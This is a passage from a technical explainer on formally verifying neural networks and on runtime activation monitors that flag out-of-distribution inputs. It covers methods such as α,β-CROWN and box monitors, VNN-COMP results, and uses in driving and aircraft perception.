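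DeepPoly and CROWN are two closely related forms of *linear relaxation*. They give every neuron one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound, and substitute these backwards from the output to the inputs. Here h₂ ≤ 0.5z₂ + 0.1, so

y ≥ (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.1 = 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 0.4

The right-hand side is lowest at (0.5, 0.5), where it is again −0.1. An unstable neuron's lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1, and the best slope depends on the rest of the network. A version called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step optimisation that trains networks. These calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, which run fast on graphics processors.

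### Exact answers and their cost

Only one neuron in the example, h₂, is unstable, so there are two cases. If h₂ is off, y = x₁ − x₂, which ranges over [0, 0.4] in the box. If h₂ is on, y = 1 − 2x₂, which has the same range. Splitting on this neuron therefore gives the exact answer. Splitting x₁ into k slices and using interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.2/k, which approaches the true minimum of 0 as k grows but never reaches it.

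Mixed-integer programming writes the same choice as a variable δ that must be 0 or 1:

h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ z₂, h₂ ≤ 0.2δ, h₂ ≤ z₂ + 0.2(1 − δ)

These conditions force h₂ to equal 0 when δ = 0 and z₂ when δ = 1. If δ could be any number between 0 and 1, adding the last two conditions would give h₂ ≤ 0.5z₂ + 0.1, the upper line from linear relaxation. A solver typically starts from this relaxed version and fixes δ at 0 or 1 when the relaxed answer is not good enough.

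The first verifiers for neural networks used satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which treats the neurons' on-off states as logical statements linked by arithmetic. An SMT solver searches for an input that violates the requirement, and if it rules out every case, no such input exists. NeuralSAT, a newer tool from George Mason University, builds on this approach. When it finds an impossible combination of states, it records the reason as a new rule, which can exclude many other combinations.

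Deciding such questions for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case. If k neurons are unstable, meaning they are on for some inputs in the box and off for others, there are up to 2ᵏ cases. A small box greatly reduces the number of cases because most neurons stay on or stay off throughout it.

The strongest verifiers start with bounds that are quick to compute and split the problem into cases only where those bounds are inconclusive. α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, computes its bounds by linear relaxation on a graphics processor and splits on neurons or inputs. When it splits on a neuron, it uses the neuron's on or off state in each case to recompute the bounds. It won VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural-network verifiers, every year from 2021 to 2025, and it won again this year,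 as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

### Lipschitz constants

Another way to limit a network's output near a point is to limit how steeply it can change. A local Lipschitz constant L for a region satisfies

|y(a) − y(b)| ≤ L·‖a − b‖ for all inputs a and b in the region

where ‖a − b‖ is the largest change in any one input. In the worked example, y is either x₁ − x₂ or 1 − 2x₂. Moving both inputs by t changes either formula by at most 2t, so L = 2. Starting from y = 0.2, a move of up to 0.1 keeps y within [0, 0.4]. This happens to be the exact range, because y can both rise and fall at the full rate all the way to the edge of the box.

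Calculating the smallest valid L is hard for large networks, so a common shortcut is to multiply together limits on how much each layer can amplify a disturbance. In the example, each layer can at most double a disturbance, so L ≤ 4 and y lies in [−0.2, 0.6], a looser bound than plain intervals give.

A reachable set can be much more informative than even the best Lipschitz constant. The earlier toy network with a spike between 0.50 and 0.52 has L = 100. Its output at x = 0.5 is 0, so the constant only limits the output to between −50 and 50 for x between 0 and 1, but the output actually stays within [0, 1]. However, a Lipschitz constant covers every distance at once. If a classifier's top score leads by m, and that lead has a Lipschitz constant of L, no disturbance smaller than m/L can change the class, provided the disturbed input stays within the region where L holds.

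### How large to make the neighbourhood

Around the same training point, with r the distance each input can move, the bounds on y are:

| r | True range | Zonotope | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.4 | −0.1 to 0.4 | −0.2 to 0.4 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.6 | −0.35 to 0.6 | −0.4 to 0.6 |

At r = 0.05, even intervals prove the requirement. At r = 0.2 no method can, because the network really does violate it.

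Larger boxes cover much more of the input space, though. With ten inputs, doubling r multiplies the volume of each box by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. For a classifier, the training labels also limit how large r can be. If two training examples of different classes are a distance D apart, their boxes overlap when r is above D/2, and no network can then give every point in each box the same label as its training example.

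For sensor readings, measurement error or expected variation is a natural guide to the size of the region. The networks that Collins Aerospace contributed to VNN-COMP predict how long an aircraft component will last, and their tests vary 2 to 16 of the inputs by 5–40%. Other sizes are chosen mainly for convenience. For a power-grid test, the designers tuned the size of the disturbance by checking whether a quick search could easily find a counterexample. This is a sensible way to make a hard test for verifiers, but an operator cannot use the resulting size to judge how much the loads vary.

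Researchers working on images mostly choose the size of the box by convention. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and typical tests let each one change by 1, 2 or 8. The choice greatly affects a network's accuracy if engineers train it to be provable at that size. Ladner and colleagues list such networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. One trained for changes of 2 classified 83.5% of unaltered test photos correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that it was right throughout the box for 66.0%. For the same design trained for changes of 8, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

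### Why a box of pixels may be the wrong shape

A CIFAR-10 photo has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so the network has 3,072 inputs. A box with r = 2 around the photo contains every version with faint static that changes each value by at most 2. It does not contain the same photo with all values raised by 3, a change most people would not notice. It usually does not contain the photo shifted by one pixel either, because the values along a sharp edge may change by 100 or more. A picture with the shadow that disturbed TaxiNet would also be far outside any such box around a shadow-free picture.

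A box large enough to include a shadow would also include an enormous number of images that no camera will ever record, and the proof would probably fail on some of them. The problem is that nobody can specify which images are realistic. Lemesle and colleagues say that how to define a pedestrian in an image is an open question, and suggest that simulators or image generators may eventually provide an answer.

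Several VNN-COMP tests use other regions. One of them, MetaRoom, is based on tiny camera movements in a scanned indoor scene, for example up to a hundredth of a millimetre. Its box is the range of values each pixel takes as the camera moves. Three verifiers each settled 99 of the 100 cases, proving 93 and finding counterexamples in 6. But the box lets every pixel vary independently, so it includes combinations that no camera movement produces, and a counterexample may be one of those.

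A more promising approach is to connect an image generator to the network and verify the two together. One test does this for an aircraft taxiing controller. The generator draws the camera's view from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two variables representing changes in the surroundings. The region is then a box in four dimensions instead of thousands, and nine of the verifiers settled all 60 questions. However, the proof covers only the pictures the generator can draw. If the generator's training data had no shadows, the guarantee probably doesn't cover images with shadows.

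A test with text has a similar gap. Its designers rewrote each sentence in many ways without changing the meaning, converted the versions into lists of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing them. The best verifiers found a counterexample in 662 of 1,080 boxes and proved that the other 418 contain none. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence.

### What verifiers can handle now

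In VNN-COMP, each question consists of a network, a region and a requirement, with a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer costs 150. The organisers run every verifier on cloud computers of equal cost, and most teams choose a type with a graphics processor. In the main track of 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or about 94%. PyRAT came third with 2,679. These are some of the results for the two tools:

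| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Questions | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| Aircraft component life | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 6 min on average | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Photos, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 200 | 160 | 119 |
| Photos, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 200 | 177 | 110 |
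| Photos, 1,000 classes (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 | 18 | 15 |
| Photos, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 200 | 123 | 70 |

Some of these questions originally took days to answer for the collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 neurons each. PyRAT now proves the answers to many of them in one to three seconds. Engineers can also run α,β-CROWN on these networks from MATLAB, as MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows.

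The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The VGG-16 result is impressive for a network of 138 million parameters, but there were only 18 questions, and some allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are harder to verify, although they are about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers multiply quantities that all depend on the input, and these products are harder to bound than a ReLU. The transformer test also excludes questions that simple linear relaxation could settle, as do the tests with 100 and 200 classes. For a set of traffic-sign networks with binary weights, no verifier produced a proof for any of the 45 questions, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them.

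Splitting accounts for much of the success. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation without splitting, proved 54 of the collision-avoidance properties, compared with 139 for α,β-CROWN. Splitting also accounts for most of the remaining computing time. On 60,000 questions about six image networks that researchers had trained to be provable, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 within the limit of 1,000 seconds per question. Nearly half of these involved the most difficult network.

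Progress from year to year is hard to measure because the questions change. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 questions, but the main track then had 16 groups of tests instead of 24. The clearest change is the runner-up, Vibecheck, which finished less than 3% behind α,β-CROWN in 2026. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had produced it in two months by having Anthropic's Claude Code write the program.

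Verifiers sometimes give wrong answers. In 2026, the organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, one from α,β-CROWN, and none from PyRAT or Vibecheck. These counts exclude errors that nobody noticed. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This may be an advance, but the test's designers had removed questions with known counterexamples, and they warn that the test may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other tests. The organisers want every verifier to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check.

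Rounding is a subtler source of error. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a requirement on one computer but not on another because the two rounded differently. PyRAT can round every bound outwards so that its result holds for exact arithmetic, but only when it runs on a CPU rather than a faster GPU.

VNN-COMP problems are yes-or-no questions about a network's outputs. A monitor that stores the range of many neurons around every training point needs far more computation. Answering even one question exactly for each of 50,000 training images would take about 21 hours on one machine at 1.5 seconds per question, and 58 days at 100 seconds. An interval pass over all 50,000 images takes about as much computation as running the network 100,000 times, and it gives bounds for every neuron at once.

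## Flagging inputs whose internal activations leave the region seen in training

An activation monitor compares a network's activations on a new input with its activations on the training data. Before deployment, engineers run the training data through the trained network, record the activations at a chosen layer, and enclose them in a region that takes little memory to store. During operation, the monitor reads the activations that the network already computes for each input and warns if they fall outside the region.

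The chosen layer is usually near the output, because boxes of pixel values describe images poorly. Near the output, neurons tend to respond to larger features, and images of the same class tend to produce similar activations. All the monitors below depend on this assumption, which nobody has proved for trained networks in general.

### On-off patterns

The crudest way to record a ReLU neuron's activation is as on or off. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) collect the on-off patterns that correctly classified training images produce at one layer, and store a set of them for each class. When the network is in use, the monitor warns if a new image's pattern is missing from the set for the predicted class.

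A layer of 40 neurons has about a trillion possible on/off patterns, so ordinary images will often produce a new one. The researchers therefore also accept patterns that nearly match a stored one, as measured by Hamming distance, the number of neurons whose state differs. At distance 1, the stored pattern 001 also admits 101, 011 and 000. With 21 neurons, allowing a distance of up to 3 admits 1,562 patterns for each one stored.

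A binary decision diagram stores such large sets compactly as a graph of yes-no questions, each about one neuron. Patterns that agree on some neurons share parts of the graph. A lookup takes at most one question per neuron, however many patterns the diagram holds. The questions come in a fixed order, and *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) notes that finding the best order is NP-complete. The practical limit is around 200 neurons. For wider layers, Cheng and his co-authors monitor only the neurons that most affect the score of the predicted class.

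They tested the method on handwritten digits and on stop signs from a German traffic-sign collection. The images came from the usual validation sets, so the experiments measured whether warnings coincided with the network's mistakes.

| Images | Hamming distance allowed | Share of images flagged | Share of flagged images that the network got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
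| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% |
| Stop signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Stop signs | 1 | 15.00% | 19.44% |
| Stop signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Stop signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

With exact matching, the stop-sign monitor flagged 32.92% of images, although the network misclassified only 3.27% of traffic signs. At distance 3, it flagged 4.58%, and more than half of those images were misclassified. The sample was probably small, however, because the percentages fit a set of just 240 images, with eleven flagged at distance 3 and six of those misclassified.

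On digits, a larger allowance reduced false alarms but made the monitor miss more mistakes. Per 10,000 digits, the network made 119 mistakes. At distance 0, the monitor flagged 82 of them, along with 684 correct answers. At distance 2, it flagged 19 of the mistakes and 41 correct answers.

### Boxes for each class

On-off patterns ignore how strongly a neuron responds. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, store the lowest and highest value of each neuron instead. They build the monitor in three steps:

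1. Run the training data through the network and record the activations of each correctly classified input.
2. Within each class, sort the inputs into groups with similar activations, using a standard method called k-means. Keep adding groups until another one no longer improves the fit by more than a set amount.
3. For each group, store the smallest box that contains all its activations.

At run time, the monitor checks only the boxes of the predicted class and accepts the input if its activations lie in at least one of them. If the network calls an unfamiliar animal a dog, and its activations lie in a "cat" box but no "dog" box, the monitor raises a warning.

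In a small example from the paper, a layer of two neurons outputs (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48) for four training inputs of one class. With all four in a single group, the first neuron's range is 0.30 to 0.52 and the second's is 0.45 to 0.51. A new input with activations (0.45, 0.50) passes, and one with (0.45, 0.30) triggers a warning.

A box is stored as two numbers per neuron, however much training data there is. On a laptop, the box monitor checked 10,000 digits across four layers in 2 seconds. The on-off monitor took 17 seconds for a single layer of 40 neurons and ran out of memory on a layer of 84.

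Henzinger and colleagues tested detection by training networks on some of the classes in a data set and treating the remaining classes as unfamiliar. They also tried octagons, a more precise shape that adds limits for every pair of neurons. Boxes in four layers detected more unfamiliar digits than octagons in one layer, gave fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. The boxes were used in three more layers, but because they need so little computation, the comparison is fair for a designer with a fixed amount of computing time.

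A box monitor never flags an input used to build it. Henzinger and colleagues also prove that every warning is genuine once the boxes have "converged", meaning that no further input from a known class would enlarge them. A finite data set cannot confirm convergence, so they imitated it by adding the test images of the known classes to the boxes and testing on the same images again. This necessarily removed the false alarms. More usefully, detection of unfamiliar classes often hardly changed, so the larger boxes did not admit many more unfamiliar inputs.

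### How a distant input can pass

The two-input network from the previous section shows what a box can miss. When each input can move by up to 0.1 in either direction from the training point (0.6, 0.4), the first neuron's output lies in [0, 0.4] and the second's in [0, 0.2]. Suppose the monitor stores these two intervals as its box.

The input (0.9, 0.2) gives activations of 0.7 and 0.1. The monitor warns because 0.7 is above 0.4. The input (−3, −3.2) is much further away, but its activations are 0.2 and 0, the same as the training point's. Any monitor that reads only these two activations and accepts the training point must also accept this input, whatever shape of region it uses.

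This happens because the ReLU outputs 0 both for the second neuron's total here, −7.2, and for its total at the training point, 0. The monitor accepts every input with x₁ − x₂ of at most 0.4 and x₁ + x₂ of at most 1.2, which is an unbounded region.

Recording each neuron's total before the ReLU solves the problem here. In the neighbourhood, the second neuron's total lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so a total of −7.2 triggers a warning. The accepted region shrinks to a tilted square with twice the area of the neighbourhood. Yahiaoui and colleagues record totals this way for fully connected networks and prove that, under a mild condition on the first layer's weights, the accepted inputs form a set of bounded pieces.

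Bounded pieces can still be very large. A late layer in an image network usually has far fewer neurons than the image has pixels, so very different images can produce the same totals there.

### A guarantee against false alarms

The first activation monitor that used reachability analysis was a response to false alarms from an earlier monitor. Chih-Hong Cheng, at the car-parts maker DENSO, had put the earlier one on a network that steers a vehicle around a laboratory race track. It gave too many warnings when nothing unusual was happening, partly because the light changed slightly during the day. Enlarging the stored region with validation images did not help enough.

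Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, builds the region from a neighbourhood of each training input instead of from the training inputs alone. The engineer chooses a layer k to monitor, an earlier layer p at which to apply disturbances, and their maximum size Δ. Layer 0 is the input itself. The algorithm is:

1. For each neuron j in layer k, start with an empty range, with lower limit Lⱼ = ∞ and upper limit Uⱼ = −∞.
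2. Take a training input v and compute its values at layer p. Let every one of these values change by up to Δ, which gives a box.
3. Propagate the box from layer p to layer k. This gives bounds lⱼ and uⱼ for each neuron j that hold for every point in the box.
4. Replace Lⱼ by the smaller of Lⱼ and lⱼ, and Uⱼ by the larger of Uⱼ and uⱼ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for all the training inputs, then store the final limits.
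6. In service, run the network on the new input as usual, and warn if any neuron j in layer k is below Lⱼ or above Uⱼ.

Cheng uses interval propagation for step 3, but zonotopes or star sets would also work. The heavy computation happens before the system enters service. After that, the monitor only compares each activation with two stored numbers.

The guarantee concerns distances at layer p. If the monitor warns about an input x, then no training input v satisfies

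|xⱼ⁽ᵖ⁾ − vⱼ⁽ᵖ⁾| ≤ Δ for every neuron j in layer p

where xⱼ⁽ᵖ⁾ and vⱼ⁽ᵖ⁾ are the values of neuron j for the two inputs. When p = 0, this means that the monitor never warns about an input if some training input is within Δ of it in every coordinate.

This holds because such an input lies in one of the boxes from step 2, so its activations lie within the bounds from step 3, and the stored limits contain those bounds.

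This guarantee limits false alarms but not misses, so even a monitor that never warned about anything would satisfy it. For the same training data and layer, Cheng's box always contains the plain min-max box, so it cannot flag any input that the plain box misses. With p = 0, the monitor must also accept every adversarial example within Δ of a training image, even though the network gets it wrong.

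Combining the neighbourhoods into one box causes more misses. If the two-input network has a second training point at (0.9, 0.5), its neighbourhood gives activations between 0.2 and 0.6 for both neurons, and the combined box is [0, 0.6] × [0, 0.6]. The input (0.75, 0.75) has activations (0, 0.5), which lie in the combined box but in neither original box, so the monitor accepts it even though it is not within 0.1 of either training point. Storing a separate box for each group of similar inputs, as Henzinger and colleagues do, would reduce these misses and keep the guarantee.

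Loose bounds cause misses as well. Suppose a monitor watches the output y = h₁ − h₂ around the point (0.6, 0.4). Intervals give a stored range of [−0.2, 0.4], and zonotopes give [−0.1, 0.4]. The input (0.7, 0.6) produces −0.2, so the interval monitor accepts it and the zonotope monitor flags it. Both monitors have the same guarantee against false alarms, so the tighter method is better if engineers have the computing power to run it.

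Cheng also describes a version for on-off patterns. The monitor stores "on" for a neuron that is on throughout a neighbourhood and "off" for one that is off throughout, and it accepts both values for a neuron that can be either. Unlike the single box, the stored set is an exact union of the patterns from each training input.

In the two-input network, each neuron's output can be zero or positive when the inputs move by up to 0.1, so the on-off monitor accepts all four patterns and never warns. When the inputs move by up to 0.05, the first neuron's output stays between 0.1 and 0.3, so the monitor warns whenever that neuron is off. Cheng also proposes a finer monitor that records which of several ranges each neuron's output falls in.

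On the race track, the best ordinary monitor gave false alarms on 0.62% of images, and the robust version reduced this to 0.125%. At 30 images a second, that would be one false alarm about every 27 seconds instead of every five. Cheng reports that detection of unusual scenes, such as darkness, a construction site or ice on the track, stayed roughly the same, but gives no detection rates. Some other monitors in the trial had no false alarms but rarely warned about anything.

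The choice of p matters most for images. Small changes to all the pixels can produce very wide interval bounds after many layers, and a monitor with such wide bounds hardly ever warns. Applying the disturbance at a later layer gives tighter bounds, but Δ then measures a change in activations. An engineer can't relate a change of 0.1 in a late neuron to camera noise, as they could with a change of 2 in a pixel's colour value.

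### Counting how many limits an input breaks

A plain box monitor warns if even one neuron is slightly out of range, which becomes a problem when the boxes are small. Suppose a class has 5,000 training images and the monitor watches 100 neurons that vary independently. For any one neuron, the value from a new image from the same source is equally likely to have any rank among the 5,001 values, so it has a 2/5,001 chance of being the highest or lowest. Over 100 neurons, one box for the whole class gives a false alarm on about 4% of ordinary images.

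With 70 groups of about 71 images each, the chance that an ordinary image falls outside the range for one neuron rises to 2/72. If the 100 neurons were independent, the image would leave its own group's box about 94% of the time. Real neurons are correlated, so the true figure is lower, but dividing the data into more groups still raises it. On average, an ordinary image falls outside fewer than three of the 100 ranges, while a very unfamiliar image may fall outside dozens.

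Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring, which Yahiaoui and colleagues introduced this year, has two versions of its score. One counts how many monitored values are outside the best-fitting box, and the other adds up how far outside they are. If two values exceed their limits by 0.5 and 1, the first score is 2 and the second is 1.5. An engineer then sets a threshold on the score.

When the network assigns substantial probability to more than one class, the method can average the input's scores against each class's boxes, weighted by those probabilities. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%, and the input scores 10 against the cat boxes and 30 against the dog boxes, the combined score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18.

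The method also handles convolutional layers, which are common in image networks and compute a total at every position in the image using the same small filter. Recording every position separately would take a lot of memory, and the monitor would react whenever an object moved. Yahiaoui and colleagues instead record three numbers for each filter: the lowest total, the highest total, and the share of positions where the total is positive. They also record the activations of the last hidden layer, rescale the values that depend on overall signal strength, and build the boxes from all of these.

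The evaluation used OpenOOD, a standard set of tests for OOD detection in images. In each test, a classifier is trained on one image collection and the OOD images come from others. "Far" OOD images are very different from the training photos. For CIFAR-10, they include handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. "Near" OOD images are ordinary photos of other things, such as those in CIFAR-100. The table gives results for the version that adds up distances and averages over classes. FPR95 here is the share of familiar images flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD images; the earlier definition had the two groups the other way around. The last column is the highest AUC among eleven other detectors in the comparison.

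| Training images | OOD images | AUC | FPR95 | Best other AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 95.1% | 18.0% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 87.6% | 43.5% | 82.9% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Far | 95.1% | 22.0% | 94.0% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Far | 95.1% | 22.7% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 90.8% | 34.0% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3% | 57.3% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Near | 84.1% | 57.5% | 84.8% |
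| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Near | 77.9% | 68.0% | 81.4% |

This simple method had the highest AUC in four of the eight tests and was close to the highest in most of the others. On two transformer networks trained on ImageNet, the version that counts broken limits detected near OOD images better than any other detector tested, with AUCs of 82.3% and 83.0% against 80.1% and 79.0% for the next best.

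The error rates are still high for a safety system. The monitor in the table has to flag 18–43% of familiar images to catch 95% of far OOD images, and 34–68% to catch 95% of near OOD images. Its boxes come only from recorded data, so it has no guarantee like Cheng's for inputs close to a training image.

### Layers, groups and thresholds

Yahiaoui and colleagues tested which layers to monitor. For CIFAR-100, monitoring the last hidden layer alone gave an AUC of 83.5% on far OOD images. Adding the last three convolutional layers raised it to 90.0%, but lowered the AUC on near OOD images from 79.6% to 77.1%. Earlier layers respond to colours and textures, which separate a digit from an animal photo very well but help much less in separating one kind of animal photo from another.

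Henzinger and colleagues found that monitoring the last hidden layer was enough for digits when the network had been trained on most of the classes. When it had been trained on only a few, monitoring several layers together caught more of the unfamiliar digits. Their monitor accepts an input only if it passes the check at every monitored layer, so an extra layer can only add warnings, whether correct or false.

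The best number of boxes depends on the amount of data. As a rule, Yahiaoui and colleagues use the square root of the number of training images in a class, which is about 70 boxes for each CIFAR-10 class and 22 for each CIFAR-100 class. More boxes improved detection on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images per class. For CIFAR-100, which has only 500 images per class, more boxes made detection of near-OOD images slightly worse, probably because the extremes of a very small group are mostly due to chance.

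The choice of grouping method also matters. K-means did worse than complete linkage, which merges groups according to their two most distant members. Complete linkage avoids long, thin groups, which tend to leave a lot of empty space in a box. The researchers also group images by one set of measurements, the share of positions where each filter is active, and draw the boxes with a larger set. This lets them monitor many values without comparing images on all of them when forming groups.

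Engineers can set the threshold on familiar data alone, by choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms. For a plain box monitor, this means enlarging the boxes. In one test by Henzinger and colleagues, with five known and five unknown digits, enlarging every box by 9% removed all the false alarms. They calculated the 9% from the test images, so a real system would need separate data to set the margin.

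Tuning on examples of OOD inputs is riskier because it can make a detector look excellent on the kinds of input engineers thought of but leave it weak on others. Yahiaoui and colleagues did not use the OOD examples that OpenOOD provides for tuning, which makes their results more credible.

### Object detectors

A car's camera network has to locate and classify many objects in one image. Dario and colleagues note that there are still very few OOD methods for this task, because most research has focused on classifying whole images. Separate activation boxes for each class do not transfer directly, because a pedestrian may fill only a small corner of the picture, and most of the activations recorded under "pedestrian" would then come from the road and the buildings.

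Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2022) check the image as a whole, regardless of class, in *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*. The team, from Audi and two German research institutions, monitored PolyYolo, a network trained on street scenes from the Cityscapes collection. They set each neuron's range to its average activation over 500 training images, plus or minus about two standard deviations. Even familiar images often have some neurons outside these narrow ranges, so they score each image by the share of neurons outside.

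To set the threshold, the team scored another 100 familiar images. The monitor flags a new image if at most 5% of those images have a score at least as high. It should then flag about 5% of familiar images, if they come from the same source as the 100. At the last hidden layer, the monitor flagged 3 of 100 new Cityscapes images.

It also flagged all 100 images with salt-and-pepper noise, in which random pixels turn black or white. With smoother random noise, it flagged 7 of 100 images at the lowest level, 91 at the middle level and all 100 at the highest. Even at the lowest level, the noise made PolyYolo miss many objects, though not the large ones. As adversarial changes grew stronger, the number flagged rose from 65 to 92 to 100.

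The monitor flagged all 200 images from two other collections of driving scenes, KITTI and A2D2. Hashemi and colleagues count these as successes. But KITTI was also filmed from a car in a German city, and they do not report whether PolyYolo performed poorly on it. The monitor may have reacted to a difference in camera or image format. If the network works well on those images, an operator who changed the camera would receive many useless warnings.

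*BAM* (2024) applies box monitors to object detectors without changing the network's design or the way it learns. The leading alternatives require changes to both, including complex additions to the training objective. An operator can therefore add a box monitor to a trained detector, which matters if changing the network would mean testing it again.

### Comparing detectors on equal terms

Results from different papers are hard to compare because each team chooses its own networks, OOD images and settings. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that tunes and tests 19 detectors on any network a user supplies. The tool also generates OOD images by adding noise to familiar images or by blurring, rotating or inverting them.

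In one experiment, they tuned four detectors to tell CIFAR-10 photos from handwritten digits while accepting at least 70% of the digits. These are some of the results:

| Detector | Digits accepted | CIFAR-10 photos flagged | Japanese characters flagged | Inverted digits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 91% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Average ± spread of each neuron | 71% | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| Energy (from the output scores) | 97% | 17% | 31% | 0% |

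The box monitor flagged 9% of the digits and none of the photos, which is worse than flagging 9% of all images at random. The second detector, an earlier version of the one Hashemi and colleagues used on street scenes, flagged far more of the photos but also flagged 29% of the digits.

Box monitors did much worse in this experiment than in the tests by Henzinger and colleagues and on OpenOOD. Poor tuning is a likely reason, because the tool chose the settings for all four detectors by random search. Azeem and colleagues also report that the box monitor ran out of memory on a CIFAR-10 network. Boxes need very little memory, which suggests a problem in the clustering or the implementation. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against box monitors, but it gives engineers good reason to test one before installing it.

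No detector in the tool was best on every kind of input. GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients, had the highest AUC for digits with random noise, at 89%. Its AUC for inverted digits was 0%, so it scored every inverted digit as closer to the training data than the ordinary digits.

Results also depended on the type of processor. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far activations are from the average while allowing for correlations between neurons, separated CIFAR-10 photos from digits perfectly on a graphics processor, but on an ordinary processor its AUC was 47%, slightly worse than chance. Azeem and colleagues traced the difference to rounding errors of about one part in a million, which a standard statistics function had magnified enormously.

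## Proving safe behaviour inside a region and checking that each input is in it

An activation monitor alone can flag unusual inputs, but it does not guarantee anything about the network's output on the other inputs. To get a guarantee, engineers first prove that the network meets a requirement at every point of the monitored region. In service, the system then checks whether each input is in the region and warns the operator if it is not. Every input therefore either triggers a warning or produces an output that meets the requirement, whatever distribution the input comes from.

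The region is hard to choose because it must be small enough for the safety proof to succeed throughout it, but large enough to contain most ordinary inputs, or the system will warn constantly. An empty region would satisfy the guarantee trivially, but the system would be useless because it would warn about every input.

### Starting from an inner layer

The two-input network from earlier sections has activations h₁ and h₂ and output y = h₁ − h₂. Suppose a monitor accepts an input when h₁ is in [0, 0.4] and h₂ is in [0, 0.2]. Then y is at least 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 for every accepted input. Proving this takes one subtraction and doesn't involve the inputs x₁ and x₂.

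The guarantee therefore also covers the distant input (−3, −3.2), which the monitor accepts because its activations are 0.2 and 0. The output there is 0.2, above the guaranteed lower bound of −0.2, so the guarantee holds even though the monitor missed an OOD input. However, the guarantee covers only the stated requirement. If the correct answer at (−3, −3.2) is 5, the output is badly wrong and the operator gets no warning.

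Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020), from DENSO, the research institute fortiss and Audi, used this approach on a much larger network in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*. The Audi network takes a camera image and outputs the next point a vehicle should drive to and the direction it should face there. The team wanted to prove, for example, that this output would never steer the vehicle to the far left when the road bends to the right.

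Proving safe behaviour directly from the pixels is very hard. An image may have millions of pixels, the network has many layers, and nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as limits on pixel values. If every pixel can take any value, the verifier always finds counterexamples, but experts reject these images as unrealistic, for example because they have no texture.

The output depends on the image only through the activations at each layer. A verifier can therefore start at a layer near the output, treat its activations as the inputs, and ignore everything before it. Cheng and colleagues proceed as follows:

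1. Record the activations of the training images at the chosen layer and enclose them in a region.
2. Train a small extra network on the same activations to answer a yes-no question, such as whether the road bends to the right.
3. Ask an exact verifier whether any point in the region makes the extra network answer "yes" while the main network gives an unsafe output.
4. If no such point exists, install a monitor that warns when the activations leave the region.

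A box of each neuron's lowest and highest values was often too loose for a proof, because it allows combinations of activations that never occur together. The team therefore sometimes also recorded the lowest and highest difference between neighbouring neurons. In the two-input network, h₁ − h₂ stays between 0 and 0.4 around the training point, and adding this limit to the monitor would raise the proved minimum of y from −0.2 to 0. In this example y equals h₁ − h₂, but a larger network would have more layers between the difference and the output.

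The team proved the requirement about steering to the far left. They could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight when the road bends to the right, and they suspect that a weakness in the network is the reason. A loose region could also explain this, since it can contain points that violate the requirement but that no real image produces.

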